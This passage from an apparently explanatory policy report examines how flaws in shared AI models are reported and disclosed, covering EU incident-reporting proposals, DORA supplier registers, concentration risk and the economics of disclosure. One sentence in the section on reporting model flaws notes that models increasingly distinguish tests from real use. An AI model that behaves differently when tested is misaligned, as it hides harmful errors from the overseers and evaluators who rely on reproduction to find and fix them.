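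Splitting incident reports among authorities can hide a shared error. If ten software firms each report one overdose, each to a different country's authority, every authority sees an isolated case. The European Commission proposed that its AI Office oversee AI systems built on general-purpose models when the same company makes both the model and the system, so the proposal would not bring together reports from independent deployers. A simpler measure would be to require every incident report to name the underlying model and its version.

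### Why model flaws are hard to report

Reports of flaws in ordinary software usually list the product, the versions that contain the flaw and the version that fixes it, so users can check whether their own copy has the flaw. Users of a hosted model can check much less, because the provider can change the model's instructions, its filters or the model itself without changing its name.

Model errors also appear only some of the time. Suppose a model invents a certain package name in 2% of its answers to a question. If the provider's engineers try the question 20 times, there is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that they never see the error, and they may close the report. They would need about 150 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A reporter should therefore send the error rate and the number of attempts, not just a screenshot. The *International AI Safety Report* reports that models increasingly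 distinguish tests from real use, so an error that harms users may not appear when someone tries to reproduce it.

Corrections are often partial. If the provider reduces the error rate from 2% to 0.2%, and programmers ask similar questions 100,000 times a day, the model still gives 200 bad answers a day, so it is hard to say whether the provider has met a deadline for fixing the flaw. Retraining can also make the model worse at other work. Publication deadlines work best when the vendor can fix the flaw in time, so they are less suitable for an error that nobody knows how to remove completely.

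It may also be unclear whether a flaw lies in the model or in the deployer's instructions. The dose error might appear only when a firm's instructions ask for short letters, so that both contribute. The Commission's draft requires manufacturers to tell a component's maker only about flaws in the component itself, in the version they use. It encourages them to report problems that arise from combining the component with other code, but few deployers of a model could tell which kind of problem they had.

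*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a way to send one report to every company affected. The last proposal suits correlated errors well, and with it Churilov might not have had to report the invented names to npm.

Publishing a flaw still helps when it cannot be fully corrected, because deployers can use workarounds such as a dose check or a list of approved packages. Arora, Telang and Xu found that workarounds justify a shorter period of secrecy but can raise the total cost, because users who can protect themselves may leave the others worse off. A large hospital supplier can probably add a dose check within days, while a clinic with no programmers has to wait for the provider.

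### What banks must reveal about their suppliers

DORA has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies in the EU. Each must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and give it to supervisors. For services that support a critical or important function, the register must also list the subcontractors that the service effectively depends on.

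The supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical for the whole financial system, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They consider how the supplier's failure would affect financial stability, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. These criteria come close to measuring correlated failure directly. Only critical suppliers fall under EU-level oversight (RegTech Analyst, *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*).

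The first list, from November 18, 2025, has 19 companies. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* mentions Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology firms. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list. But Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their cloud businesses, so supervisors can look at some models that way.

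Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) argues that some suppliers missing from the list could meet the criteria. It points to a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects much of the web's traffic, which disrupted ChatGPT and many other services on the day the list was published. Cloudflare was not on the list. Morgan Lewis suggests that supervisors may reach subcontractors by examining how the designated companies choose them.

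In a 2024 rehearsal with more than 1,000 firms, only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks, though about half of the others failed fewer than five. Missing entries should become rarer with practice, but the register's design also leaves out some dependence. It sorts services into 19 types, including cloud software and data analysis, and has no separate type for AI models.

The largest gap in disclosure is models inside other vendors' products. Suppose 100 banks report to a supervisor. Twenty rent a certain model directly, and another 50 use it only through products from other vendors, such as software that summarises customers' complaints. If just ten of those 50 use it for a critical function, the registers would show at most 30 of the 70 banks that depend on the model, even if every bank filled in its register correctly. A bank also has to rely on its vendors to say which model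 they use, and a vendor may switch models without telling the bank.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. A third of the firms' AI uses came from outside suppliers, and the top three model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers named. Almost half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because it came from someone else. If firms don't fully understand the AI they know about, their reports about models inside other products are probably even less reliable.

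DORA also requires firms to consider concentration before they sign a contract for a critical function. They must assess whether they could replace the supplier and weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using several suppliers. Using several is optional, so a bank can comply by explaining why it relies on one. The assessment concerns the bank's own exposure, not how many of its competitors use the same model.

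### When disclosure changes behaviour

Flaw disclosure puts pressure on a provider only if the provider loses something when people find out. In the earlier example, a liability cap meant that a repair costing $200,000 a year saved the provider only $50,000 in payouts. Suppose it earns a profit of $2,000 a year from each of its 1,000 deployers. The repair becomes worthwhile if publishing the fault would otherwise drive away at least 75 of them, because

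**payouts avoided + profit from customers kept ≥ cost of the repair.**

A provider could plausibly lose 7.5% of its customers if they run simple products that can switch models easily. That loss is less likely among deployers whose agents depend on one model, and CrowdStrike kept most of its business after a very public failure. When every leading model makes the same error, customers have no better model to move to, so publishing the error puts little pressure on any single provider.

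Disclosure can still help deployers who keep using the model. A firm that can't switch can add a dose check, and a hospital can tell its doctors what to look for. A published warning also strengthens a later negligence claim against a provider or deployer that ignored it. Patients get the least direct benefit, since they rarely know which model wrote their letter.

Disclosing dependence does even less by itself to change a deployer's choice. The 401st customer in the attacker example could know exactly how many others use the model and still have no reason to consider the losses that its joining causes them. Publishing the names of each model's users could also save attackers the work of finding victims. Giving the names to supervisors and publishing only totals is safer, and the totals would still help insurers estimate how many claims one failure could trigger.

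Supervisors can do more with the information than deployers can. Under DORA, they can inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes. If it refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the supplier. That threat is strong when only a few banks would have to move, but if most banks depend on the same model and have no tested replacement, carrying it out could cause the failure supervisors want to prevent.
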